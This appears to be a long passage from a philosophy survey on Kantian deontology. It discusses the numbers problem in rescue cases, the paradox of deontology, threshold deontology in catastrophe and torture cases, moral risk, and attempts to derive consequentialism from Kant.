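Paul Hurley continues to challenge the idea that people must find consequentialism compelling. In *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, a review of Hurley's 2024 book, Cummiskey (2026) considers the book's project more modest than he first expected. Hurley mostly answers arguments for consequentialism instead of arguing that it is false. This weakens the paradox if the paradox depends on one of those arguments. But a Kantian who says that reasons need not concern outcomes still has to say when they do, because outcomes plainly matter in some choices.

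Suppose a lifeboat pilot can reach either five people drowning near one rock or one person drowning near another. Almost everyone thinks she should go to the five, but it is hard to explain why if five people are not worth more than one. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek accepted that the larger number gives her no reason to go to the five, and said he would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. Most Kantians would prefer to avoid this conclusion.

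Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have defended a way to favour the larger group without adding up the value of lives:

1. If there is one person near each rock, their claims to rescue are equal, and the pilot may toss a coin.
2. A second person then appears near the first rock.
3. If the pilot still tosses a coin, she does just what she would have done if the second person had not been there.
4. That person can complain that she gave their life no weight.
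5. So she should let their claim break the tie and go to the first rock.

The same argument applies when more people appear there. A critic may object that this reintroduces addition, because the second person's claim can break the tie only if the pilot considers it together with the first person's. But she only has to think that each person gives her a reason to go, not that two people have twice as much dignity as one.

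Kiesewetter (2023) argues in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number* that a right counts for or against an act without settling by itself whether the act is right. On this view, the pilot could say that five rights to rescue outweigh one. The view is more worrying for Carl, because if his right not to be killed is also something to weigh, enough rights on the other side might outweigh it.

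Kantians who would save the five swimmers need to explain why Ann should not kill one stranger, Carl, to save five others. The natural explanation is that the five and Carl have different claims on her. The five have a claim to her help, and a claim against their would-be murderers not to be killed. Carl has a claim against Ann not to be killed. A claim not to be killed is stronger than a claim to help, so there is no tie for the larger number to break.

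This seems to be the best Kantian answer, and it also deals with the traps. Each of the five could complain that Ann killed them yesterday, but all she can do for them now is help, and Carl still has a claim that she not kill him. But it depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and on something like Quinn's and Woollard's argument that people have a special say over what others do to them. The fact that dignity has no price does not explain the difference between the two cases, because the swimmers have dignity too.

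Scheffler thought that the paradox left much of Kant's ethics untouched, including moral worth and the question of whether reason requires people to test their maxims. The paradox challenges the idea that the categorical imperative can both be a requirement of reason and support constraints. A Kantian who relies on claims therefore has to connect them with the categorical imperative. The humanity formula offers a connection, since Ann would be using Carl in a way that he could not agree to. But the formula still has to be read as a limit on how she may treat people, not as an instruction to minimise such treatment, and Scheffler questions that reading.

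### What onlookers should prefer

The argument so far has concerned what Ann should do. Bruns (2021) distinguishes several versions of the puzzle, including ones about people's goals, preferences and the value of outcomes. Richard Yetter Chappell, the consequentialist who rejected Lenman's "swamping principle", has developed a version about preferences. He published an early form of it in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020).

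It starts from a principle that Kieran Setiya defended in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). Setiya thinks that, in general, if you should not harm one person in a way that will benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. So a bystander who sees Ann with her gun should hope that she does not shoot Carl, even though the other five will then die. This preference is agent-neutral, because it does not depend on who does the shooting.

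Yetter Chappell compares three outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Number of murders |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Ann does nothing, and the five murderers succeed | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Ann kills Carl, and the other five people live | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Ann kills Carl, but the five murderers succeed anyway | 6 |

In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he argues that a deontologist cannot rank them consistently. He calls one outcome "vastly" preferable to another if the difference is greater than one additional ordinary murder would make. The argument is:

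1. It is wrong for Ann to kill Carl, so she should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. Onlookers should have the same preference.
3. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention, which contains the same murder of Carl and five more murders that do no good at all.
4. Failed Prevention is no worse than six murders that people commit for fun, because Ann's wish to save lives cannot make her act worse than theirs.
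5. Five Killings is preferable to six such murders, but not vastly, because the difference is one murder.
6. So Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
7. But by the first three steps it must be, because it is preferable to something that is itself vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.

The inconsistency is easier to see with numbers. Give Five Killings a score of −5 and six ordinary murders a score of −6. Failed Prevention then scores at least −6. A deontologist has to put One Killing to Prevent Five below −5, because she thinks Ann should not bring it about. So Ann's success and her failure differ by less than one, although five people's lives depend on which happens. Yetter Chappell needs to assume only that the gap between the best and worst of three outcomes is larger than the gap between the middle one and the worst, not that the badness of murders can literally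 be added up.

In *Preference and Prevention*, Yetter Chappell (2022) concludes that constraints are incompatible with taking their violations seriously. If he is right, a deontologist has to say that once Ann has killed Carl to save five others, it does not matter very much whether the five survive. The objection is powerful because deontologists usually defend the constraint against killing by saying how serious murder is.

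Setiya replies to part of this by considering how the events unfold. If someone will die unless another person wrongly kills to save them, he thinks the situation is already as bad as if they were going to die: "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done." Killing Carl then makes things worse. Setiya accepts that onlookers should even prefer two random murders to Ann's one, because he thinks five are better than hers, and two are better than five.

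Yetter Chappell thinks this defence makes the problem worse. If the damage has already been done, it hardly matters whether Ann succeeds in saving the five. In *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), he had made another objection. Suppose that each of the five murderers is also killing one person to prevent five murders. If each of their killings is worse than five ordinary murders, and Ann's is worse than all of theirs, then hers must be worse than 25 ordinary murders. The figure grows with each further layer of killings meant to prevent others.

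A commenter on that post suggested a more charitable reading, on which Ann's act is not especially terrible. Her act adds one death to five evils, which saving the victims in this way does not cancel. One Killing to Prevent Five would then be about as bad as six murders. This avoids the growing numbers, and Yetter Chappell found it plausible. But it makes Ann's success as bad as her failure, which is hard to believe, because saving five people must be good in some respect, even if she should not have done it that way.

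An unsigned reply to the same post argues that the conclusions sound odd only because people assume that the badness of an outcome depends in a simple way on the badness of its parts. If we ask instead what people should prefer, the reply argues, the answer will seem as plausible as the duty it comes from. This argument may support the preference for Five Killings over One Killing to Prevent Five, but it doesn't help with the comparison between Ann's success and her failure, where the only difference is that five more people die.

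### Quiet and robust deontology

A deontologist's simplest reply is to reject the argument's second premise. Yetter Chappell calls this view quiet deontology. A quiet deontologist thinks that Ann must not kill Carl, but that onlookers have no reason to hope she doesn't and may want her to, since more people will live. A robust deontologist thinks that everyone should want Ann to respect the constraint. Yetter Chappell means his argument to refute only the robust view, and he reports that nearly all the deontologists who commented on his paper preferred the quiet one.

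Quiet deontology can look strange. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), Yetter Chappell imagines a bystander, Ard, who shouts encouragement to someone about to push a man off a bridge to save five people. When the would-be pusher tells Ard to do it himself, Ard says he mustn't, because it would be wrong. It would be just as wrong for the other person, but Ard says that doesn't concern him.

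Ard is ridiculous partly because he is shouting. A commenter pointed out that someone can prefer the lesser of two evils without liking it or urging anyone to bring it about. A bystander who is dismayed when Ann refuses to kill Carl may be dismayed at the five murderers rather than at her. Yetter Chappell accepted that this reply was available but was not sure it removed the awkwardness.

He also thinks quiet deontologists should stop opposing other people's useful wrongdoing. If a robot would carry out a killing like Ann's whenever most onlookers voted for it, he thinks the quiet deontologists among them should abstain and let the consequentialists win. He extends this to public policy, and asks why quiet deontologists argue against policies they think are wrong but beneficial.

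One practical answer is that officials who believe they may kill for the greater good will often misjudge the consequences, so quiet deontologists may expect better results if most people accept the constraint. Yetter Chappell agrees that this position is consistent but thinks it should make them more sympathetic to consequentialists who recommend firm rules for the same reason. A commenter proposed another answer, a constraint against letting people die as a means to saving others. A bystander who could easily stop Ann would then have to protect Carl, even if she wished she were too far away to do anything.

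A deeper question is why Ann should care about a constraint that everyone else hopes she will break. But people can have serious duties that others hope they won't fulfil. A defence lawyer ought to do her best for a client whom everybody, perhaps including her, would like to see in prison. A consequentialist will reply that people want lawyers in general to behave this way because trials would be less fair otherwise. That is one reason for the duty, but the lawyer also owes it to her client. Ann may similarly owe it to Carl not to kill him.

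Dougherty prefers a robust view. He thinks deontologists can hold that each person should ensure that *nobody* kills to prevent more killings, rather than only that *she herself* does not. If Ann could kill one person to prevent several killings, a bystander should then want her to refuse, and should stop her if possible. This answers the charge that deontologists only want to keep their own hands clean, since they would be just as opposed to the killing if someone else did it. Dougherty adds that one could offer such a view as a version of Kantianism.

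However, the paradox comes back in a new form. Suppose Beth can kill one person to stop five people like Ann from each killing someone to prevent other murders. If everyone should ensure that nobody kills for that reason, it seems that Beth should kill. Dougherty can add a rule against what Beth would do, since he allows a matching agent-neutral rule for every agent-relative one. But he would then need another rule for someone who could stop five people like Beth. These rules are consistent, but they do not explain why all these killings are wrong.

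A robust deontologist may also say that Yetter Chappell has combined preferences that belong to different moments. Before Ann acts, a bystander opposes the killing because of what it would do to Carl. Once he is dead, nobody can prevent that, and the bystander desperately hopes that the other five will survive. These attitudes are consistent. But Yetter Chappell asks for a ranking of complete outcomes, including the acts that lead to them. If the bystander learns the next day that either Five Killings or One Killing to Prevent Five took place, but not which, she must still decide what to hope for. Many people who would have tried to stop Ann would probably hope that only Carl had died.

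A commenter raised another case that supports the same answer. Six people want to commit murder for fun, and if the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. Yetter Chappell agreed that an impartial bystander should prefer one murder to five here, but was not immediately sure how to reconcile this with what he thought deontologists should say about other cases. It would be strange to prefer five murders to one only when the single murderer was trying to save lives.

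Kantians may be able to combine the two views, because Kant distinguishes willing something from merely wishing for it. A Kantian bystander can wish for the five to live and be glad if they do. But if she advises Ann to kill Carl, or votes for the robot to do it, she acts on a maxim of her own and treats Carl as something to use. She should therefore tell Ann not to kill him, and she may protect him if she can. Yetter Chappell would ask why she should work against an outcome that she would be glad to hear about. She would have to answer that she has a duty to Carl that she can't meet by saving other people.

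## Whether duties hold when the alternative is catastrophe

Many people who think it is wrong to kill one person to save five strangers become less sure as the number of strangers rises. Suppose a terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in a city and will reveal where it is only if the police torture his innocent mother. If they refuse, a million people will die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people would think a moral theory absurd if it forbade torture in this case.

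This objection applies only to absolutists. Other deontologists can say that constraints give way when enough lives are at stake, but they then have to explain how many lives are enough, and why.

### Kant on letting the world perish

Kant seems to side with the absolutists. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:378), he admits that the saying *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "let justice be done though the world perish", sounds a little boastful, but he says it is true.

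Kant's German version of the saying "fiat iustitia, pereat mundus" ("let justice be done, though the world perish") is milder than the Latin. It says that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish because of it. Kant is writing about rulers who break agreements and ignore rights when it suits them, and he takes the saying to mean that people in power must not deny anyone their rights out of dislike for them or sympathy for someone else. He warns that it does not entitle people to insist on their own rights as harshly as possible. He also does not expect a disaster, since he says that having fewer bad people in the world will not end it (8:379). So he is not thinking about a choice between torturing someone and losing a city.

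In the Doctrine of Right, Kant rejects the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish. If justice perishes, he writes, there is no longer any value in people living on the earth (6:332). His example is a proposal from doctors to spare a criminal condemned to death if he undergoes a dangerous experiment that could benefit everyone. Kant thinks a court should reject the proposal with contempt. The example concerns sparing a guilty man, but Kant's reason seems to apply to harming an innocent one too.

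Kant comes closest to making an exception in a footnote to his 1793 essay on theory and practice (8:300). He says a son may have to report his father to prevent a catastrophe for the state, because the duty to the state is unconditional and the duty to the father is not. This reasoning does not allow the police to torture an innocent woman, since Kant would hardly call the duty not to do so conditional.

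### The absolutist's defence

An absolutist can agree that a million deaths would be far worse than one mother's suffering, yet deny that this settles whether the police may torture her. Nagel argues that a constraint is absolute only if it rules out any calculation of what would justify breaking it. If people owe a justification to the person they treat terribly, the police have to find something about the mother that makes it appropriate to torture her. There is nothing about her that does, and the need of the million people in the city for help is a fact about them, not her.

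Some absolutists refuse to discuss such cases. Anscombe wrote that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to execute an innocent person "shows a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. This attitude may be sensible in a judge, but it does not answer someone who is considering the bomb case and wants to know what to do.

Other opponents of torture say real life never provides the certainty the example assumes. The police may have the wrong family, or the terrorist may not care about his mother. These opponents also say that officials who are allowed to torture in rare cases will soon do it in common ones. *Heaven*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reports that the American judge Richard Posner also feared torture would spread. He thought it was occasionally necessary, but he wanted the law to ban it outright and officials to make unacknowledged exceptions, because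 any regular procedure would lead to overuse.

These are good reasons for a legal ban, but they concern the results of allowing torture and do not show that torture would be wrong if the police really were certain. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, makes a similar complaint about the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defends an absolute prohibition. In her view, his arguments either depend on religious conviction or support only a utilitarian rule. McMahan (2008), though firmly opposed to torture, argues in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* that the case against it cannot plausibly be absolutist.

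The absolutist's position looks worst if the mother lives in the city. If the police refuse to torture her, the bomb will kill her along with everyone else. The constraint is supposed to protect her, but here she would be better off if the police broke it. An absolutist can correctly reply that the police would still be using her, but it is hard to believe that this matters more than her life and everyone else's.

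Nagel thinks people should keep to absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", in which case it may become impossible to keep to them. Even then, he says, a person who breaks one cannot claim to be justified: "It does not become all right." This describes how a decent person might feel after torturing someone to save a city, but it is less helpful to police deciding beforehand whether to do it.

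Bernard Williams thought that such situations are beyond morality and that people in them just act. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he also seemed to think that some ways of acting would be better than others. Another suggestion is that the torture would be wrong but the torturer would deserve praise. The police would then still have to decide whether to avoid doing wrong or to do what deserves praise.

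### Thresholds and supreme emergencies

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks Nozick nearly takes back the absolutism of the rest of the book in this footnote.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called his answer threshold deontology: constraints hold until the harm of keeping them passes some level, after which people may break them, and perhaps must. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore would not allow anyone to torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but would allow it if the number were large enough. Moore compares the constraint to a dam, which holds back rising water until the water gets high enough to spill over.

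Threshold deontologists usually set the threshold high. Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on murder, and others would require hundreds or thousands. The threshold may also depend on the victim. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture* describes the view of Uwe Steinhoff, a threshold deontologist who thinks torture is justifiable in certain cases of self-defence. Someone who agrees with him about torturing a terrorist may still think the police could torture the terrorist's mother only if many more lives were at stake.

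Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in what Winston Churchill called a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. Walzer thought that Britain met both conditions for a time after the fall of France in 1940, when a Nazi victory seemed close and only bombers could reach Germany. In his view, it no longer did after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, when British bombers killed most of their victims. He thought the rule should hold until the last moment and then give way, rather than weaken gradually as the stakes rose, and that leaders who break it still bear the guilt for what they do.

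Even a real emergency justifies killing civilians only if the killing is likely to help. A 1941 British government study found that only about one in three of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The same condition applies to torturing someone to find the bomb in the city. Suppose a threshold deontologist would allow torture to save 1,000 lives. If 10,000 people are at risk but torture has only a 5 per cent chance of working, the police can expect to save 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 lives, which is below the threshold. So threshold deontologists and absolutists will agree about nearly every real case.

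### Why 1,000 and not 999

Threshold deontologists still have to say where the threshold is. Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is to murder one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is to murder one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. Ellis argues that she seems committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

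1. At some number, the act changes from wrong to right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Many people reply that a wise person will use judgement. Ellis considers this a bluff, because judgement has to be based on something. A doctor who judges that a patient has appendicitis is responding to symptoms, but nothing about 57 hostages seems to show that they are enough to override a duty when 56 are not.

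A more popular reply is that the boundary is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are clearly bald. In the same way, Act 1 might be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with no sharp line between them. Ellis accepts that this could remove the sharp line, but he thinks a vague range would be just as arbitrary. If someone says the acts become right somewhere between Act 50 and Act 60, we can still ask why not between Act 7 and Act 20. Rough agreement among people settles where red turns into orange, but it could not settle a moral question, because a whole society can be wrong about what is right.

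Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes finding thresholds by asking people other than absolutists and act consequentialists for their intuitions. This might show roughly what common sense allows, but it would not give a reason to think common sense is right. Excluding the people who disagree most also makes agreement easier to find.

But Ellis's argument would also count against duties that nearly everyone accepts. A man who sees a child drowning must rescue her if he would only ruin his shoes, but not if he would lose both legs. Nobody can say exactly how much he must stand to lose before he may refuse. Comparing the losses doesn't settle this, because the child would lose more than he would in either case. Yet people still believe that he has a duty to rescue her and that the duty has a limit. If this duty can have a limit that nobody can locate, it is hard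 to see why a constraint cannot have one too.

To explain why there should be a limit, Moore argues in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the most stringent obligation prevails both below and above the threshold. If so, the threshold is the point at which the duty to rescue people becomes more stringent than the duty not to harm someone. This is a good answer to the charge that deontologists add thresholds ad hoc to save their theory, though it still requires an account of what makes a duty more or less stringent.

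### Adding one more person to the danger

Alexander thinks thresholds lead to strange results even if we know where they are. Suppose the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb near 99 hostages, so the police may not torture his innocent mother to make him reveal where it is. A man in a wheelchair is far enough away to survive the explosion, though it might injure him. The police trick him into moving closer, where he could not escape in time. Now 100 lives are at stake, so the police torture the mother, the terrorist tells them where the bomb is, and everyone survives. Even the man in the wheelchair is no worse off, because he no longer risks an injury.

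Cook replies that the police may not trick the man, because they would be using him as a means to torturing someone else. He is right that they would wrong the man, but the difficulty remains even when nobody is tricked. Suppose a stranger wanders towards the bomb by accident. The 99 hostages, whom the police were going to leave to die, should welcome her arrival, because it permits the police to torture the mother and rescue everybody. It seems odd that the mother's protection should depend on whether one more person happens to be in danger.

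In another of Alexander's cases, the terrorist has hidden 100 hostages in separate places, each with a bomb. The police begin to torture his mother, and he reveals where one hostage is. If torture is permissible only to save at least 100 people, it seems the police must now stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook answers that they may continue, because saving 100 people justifies the torture from start to finish. But a second police force might have only 99 hostages to save from the beginning. Both forces would then have 99 lives left to save, yet Cook would let only the first torture an innocent woman.

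A vague threshold makes these cases less striking, because no single arrival turns a clearly wrong act into a clearly right one. But a large enough group still can. If 50 hostages are clearly too few and 500 are clearly enough, then 450 more people wandering into danger together would make a clearly wrong act clearly right. That seems more reasonable, but only because so many more lives are at stake.

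### Fixed thresholds and sliding scales

A threshold may be fixed or may depend on how serious the wrong is. On a sliding scale, a person needs to prevent much less harm to justify a lie than to justify a murder. The sliding scale also gives better answers when there is more than one victim. Suppose the threshold for killing one innocent person is 1,000 lives, and that once it is reached, a fixed-threshold view simply tells people to save as many lives as possible:

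| Lives at risk | Innocent people one would have to kill to save them | Fixed threshold | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1,000 | 1 | Permissible | Permissible |
| 1,000 | 900 | Permissible | Wrong |
| 900,000 | 900 | Permissible | Permissible |

If the threshold is fixed at 1,000 lives, nobody may kill one person to save 999, but anyone may kill 900 to save 1,000, which is hard to accept. A sliding scale avoids this result because killing 900 people is a much greater wrong than killing one, so more lives must be at stake to justify it.

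But a sliding scale also invites the charge that threshold deontologists are really consequentialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the economist Amartya Sen, suggests that such a scale may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. If Ann counts each killing she commits as 1,000 deaths and tries to keep the total as low as possible, she will kill one person to save more than 1,000 but not to save five.

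The two views still differ about the traps that Ann set yesterday, which will kill five people unless she kills Carl. If each of her killings counts as 1,000 deaths, she should kill him, because his death counts as 1,000 and the other five count as 5,000. A threshold deontologist will say she should not, because only five lives are at stake. The consequentialist can reach the same verdict by giving extra weight only to what Ann does *now*. But then the same outcome has a different value for each person at each moment, which is far from the idea that everyone should try to make the world as good as possible.

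The two views also give different reasons. A threshold deontologist thinks that if Ann kills Carl to save a city, she still has to answer for what she did to him, perhaps by apologising to his family and compensating them. Saul Smilansky objects that someone who lets results override constraints is a pluralist, not a deontologist, but this is mostly a dispute about labels. Unlike consequentialists, the threshold deontologist believes that some acts are wrong for reasons other than the value of their results, and usually wrong even when the results would be better.

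### Duties and risk

Absolutists face a further problem even without a catastrophe, because people can seldom be certain that what they are about to do breaks no duty. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), imagined two skiers on different slopes, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. In their example, he may kill someone who is trying to commit murder but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident, and he does not know which either skier is doing.

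Huemer sets out three policies that an absolutist could follow:

- **Take no risk at all.** Then almost everything is forbidden, since nearly any act might break a promise that one has forgotten.
- **Apply the duty only when certain of breaking it.** Then it hardly ever applies.
- **Accept risks up to some level.** The marksman might shoot, for example, if he is at least 95 per cent sure that he will not kill an innocent person.

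Accepting some risk seems the most sensible policy, but it leads to a puzzle. Suppose the marksman is 96 per cent sure that each of two skiers is guilty, and the guilt of one is independent of the guilt of the other. He may shoot either of them. But the probability that both are guilty is only about 92 per cent (0.96 × 0.96), so it seems that he may not shoot both. Yet what he does to one skier has no effect on whether he should shoot the other.

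The same thing happens in courts. If juries convict whenever they are 96 per cent sure, then after 17 convictions it is slightly more likely than not that at least one innocent person has been convicted. A stricter standard of proof only delays this. An absolutist who considers the combined risk across cases will therefore have to close the courts.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Ron Aboodi, David Enoch and Adi Borer reply that the risks should not be combined, because constraints protect people individually, not as a group. Each skier can demand that the marksman be sure enough about him, and the marksman is. The two skiers have no further complaint as a pair.

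This seems right about the skiers, but Huemer shows that it can go badly wrong. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death on anyone, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids the shooting but allows the soldier to destroy a city. A defender needs another rule against acts that are certain to kill innocent people, and must then explain why that rule does not also forbid running a system of courts for fifty years.

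Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to explain where the acceptable level of risk comes from. Suppose a woman has a ticket to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help her friend Petunia paint her house. An absolutist thinks that keeping a duty is better than any pleasure, and that breaking one is worse than missing any pleasure. If the chance that she promised is a half, her choices look like this:

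| | She promised (50%) | She did not promise (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia | She keeps a duty | A fairly pleasant afternoon |
| Go to the game | She breaks a duty | A very pleasant afternoon |

Helping Petunia gives her at least as good a chance as the game of achieving any given result or better, and for some results it gives her a better chance. Tarsney therefore argues that choosing the game would be irrational. But if the chance that she promised falls to 49 per cent, the game gives her a 51 per cent chance of something at least as good as a very pleasant afternoon, while helping Petunia gives her only a 49 per cent chance. The argument then no longer rules out going to the game.

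So the threshold of one half is not arbitrary, at least in simple cases. But it allows far too much risk for a judge, who should not sentence someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that serious constraints seem to need more caution, and leaves room for stricter rules. He also thinks that a deontologist should judge each choice separately, so the marksman may shoot both skiers if he may shoot each one. Awkwardly, if he can hit the skiers only together, with a single bullet, he faces one choice with too high a risk and has to let twenty people die, but he may use that same bullet if he could also have shot them one at a time.

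Other proposals concern how people should think about risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the idea that absolutists could ignore very small chances of breaking a duty, though these chances add up over many acts. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes the probability of a harm from how abnormal it would be. If all the evidence points to a man's guilt, his innocence would need a special explanation, however many other people the courts convict.

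Threshold deontologists have an easier answer, because they do not give constraints infinite weight. Suppose killing an innocent skier counts as heavily as 100 deaths. A 4 per cent risk of doing so then counts as 0.04 × 100 = 4 deaths, which is less than the ten that the marksman will prevent. Shooting both skiers counts as eight deaths and prevents twenty. He may therefore shoot either or both. Tarsney objects that this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That may be a reason for an absolutist to dislike the answer, but it gives sensible advice, which the absolutist's alternatives often fail to do.

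Kant's own view about moral risk, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:185–186), is that people must not do anything they think might be wrong. His example is an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for his beliefs. The inquisitor may be confident that God wants this, but he can't be certain, and he is certain that it is normally wrong to kill a man for his religion.

Kant requires certainty that an act is right, not certainty about all the facts, so he does not rule out taking any risk. A judge can be certain that it is right to convict people on overwhelming evidence, even though she knows that some of them may be innocent. Her maxim is to punish those whose guilt the prosecution has proved, and it is the same in her thousandth trial as in her first, which deals with the puzzle about adding risks. But she still has to decide how much proof to require, and it is hard to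 see how she could do so without considering how many innocent people would be imprisoned and how many criminals would go free under each standard.

### Whether a Kantian can allow exceptions

Kant says that duties cannot conflict, but that their grounds can, and the stronger ground then prevails (6:224). A Kantian could use this to defend a threshold, by arguing that the needs of a million people are a stronger ground than the mother's claim not to be tortured. But Kant does not explain what makes one ground stronger than another, and he never suggests that a need becomes a stronger ground when enough people share it.

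The usual Kantian reason for saving the larger group of swimmers does not support a threshold either. That argument uses an extra person's claim to rescue to break a tie between equal claims. The mother's claim not to be tortured is stronger than a stranger's claim to help, so there is no tie to break, and adding more strangers does not create one. To reach a threshold, a Kantian has to let claims to help add up until together they outweigh a stronger claim. She can still forbid Ann to kill Carl, since five such claims may fall far short. She can also deny that she is measuring what people are worth, because she is comparing only what they may demand of her. But she has accepted a kind of addition that many Kantians wanted to avoid.

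She might prefer to write the exception into the maxim: "I will never torture an innocent person, unless nothing else will save a million lives." People could all act on this maxim without defeating its purpose, so there is no contradiction in conception. They also seem able to will it as a law, since each of them is far more likely to be one of the million than the person tortured. But this argument justifies too much. If good odds justify the exception, they also justify killing Carl in Ann's case, where someone equally likely to be any of the six strangers has a five-in-six chance of being saved by his death.

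The humanity formula allows a narrower exception. If the mother lives in the city, the bomb will kill her unless the police find it, so she could share their goal and has a strong reason to accept even being tortured to achieve it. A Kantian who asks what a person *could* agree to may therefore permit the torture, though one who requires her actual consent will not. The argument is strongest when keeping the duty would destroy everyone, including the person it protects, which is also the case where absolutism looked worst. But if the mother lives safely in another country, she gains nothing from the torture, and a Kantian who still wants to permit it has to rely on the number of people in the city.

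## Attempts to derive consequentialism from Kant, or constraints from consequentialism

A Kantian who thinks torture can be justified to save a city, because so many people live there, has accepted part of consequentialism. Some philosophers think she should accept much more of it, because Kant's own principles lead to consequentialism. Others start from consequentialism and try to show that it can forbid Ann from killing one person even to stop Ben from killing two.

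### Hare's utilitarian Kant

In *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?* (1997), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argues that Kant was not a utilitarian but could have been, because his theory allows, and perhaps requires, one kind of utilitarianism. Hare thinks Kant missed this because a puritanical upbringing had given him fixed opinions about lying, suicide and capital punishment.

Hare starts with Kant's remark that other people's ends must as far as possible be my ends (4:430). He argues that if I make them mine, I will treat conflicts between them as I treat conflicts among my own ends, and give equal weight to equally strong preferences. The result is a utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's rational preferences.

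Hare reaches the same conclusion from the universal law formula. If I will a maxim for every similar situation, I must also will it for situations in which I am one of the other people affected. Suppose a landlord wants to evict an elderly tenant to house three families. He has to imagine being the tenant and being a member of each family. Hare thinks the landlord could then will only the maxim that does the most good for all of them taken together.

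Hare admits that Kant's duties to oneself do not fit this picture. Kant says that someone who commits suicide to escape suffering uses himself merely as a means (4:429). Hare replies that a person in unbearable pain can obviously share the end of escaping it. Hare also sees no contradiction in willing that people on a fertile island spend their lives in idleness. He says the best argument against idleness is that idle people could have been helping others, a utilitarian argument that Kant did not use.

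Hare thinks he and Kant agree about duties to others, but here too he departs from Kant's text. Kant condemns a false promise to repay a loan because the lender cannot share the borrower's end. Hare likes this argument, but for a utilitarian the lender's wish not to be deceived is only one preference among several. If the money would save a family from starving, the family's preferences could outweigh the lender's. Kant thinks the promise is wrong however much it helps others. He does tell us to adopt other people's ends, but that does not require adding them up. A woman can make both her brothers' ends her own without thinking that she may cheat one whenever the other would gain more than the first would lose.

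Hare further claims that if consequentialism is properly defined, it is hard to see how anyone could fail to be a consequentialist. He argues that to act is to make a difference to the world, and that killing is wrong because it causes a death. In his view, moral principles determine which consequences are morally relevant. On this definition Kant is a consequentialist, but so is Anscombe, who thought that nothing could justify killing an innocent person as a means. Hare has shown that everyone cares about some results, but this doesn't help us decide what Ann should do.

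Timmermann answered Hare in *Why Kant Could not Have Been a Utilitarian* (2005), arguing that Kant's theory would not have been utilitarian even if its practical advice had matched a utilitarian's. One of his reasons is that utilitarians cannot treat rational contradiction as the source of moral demands. This seems right. If a utilitarian makes a false promise that does more harm than good, she has misjudged its effects, but her will does not contradict itself.

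### Cummiskey's argument from the value of persons

Cummiskey (1996), in *Kantian consequentialism*, relies on the humanity formula more than on universal law. He does not say that Kant justified morality by its good results. He accepts Kant's method, which is to ask what a free and rational agent is committed to, and argues that the method leads to a duty to promote value. The argument, as Saja (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm kantowski D. Cummiskeya i D. Parfita a autonomia podmiotu*, presents it, runs roughly like this:

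1. Rational beings are ends in themselves and have unconditional value.
2. The rational response to such value is to promote it, which means protecting rational beings and the conditions they need to flourish.
3. All rational beings have equal value.
4. So someone who cannot protect everyone should protect as many as possible.
5. Nothing in Kant's account of rational agency rules out sacrificing some people when this is the only way to protect more.
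6. So people should sometimes sacrifice a few to save many.

Cummiskey's view is not utilitarian, because it ranks people's capacity to reason and choose for themselves above their happiness. Nobody may destroy that capacity to increase happiness, so he would not kill the repair worker to please a billion football fans. He also forbids using people for private gain. But Carl's life and the five other lives rank equally, so on his view Ann should kill Carl.

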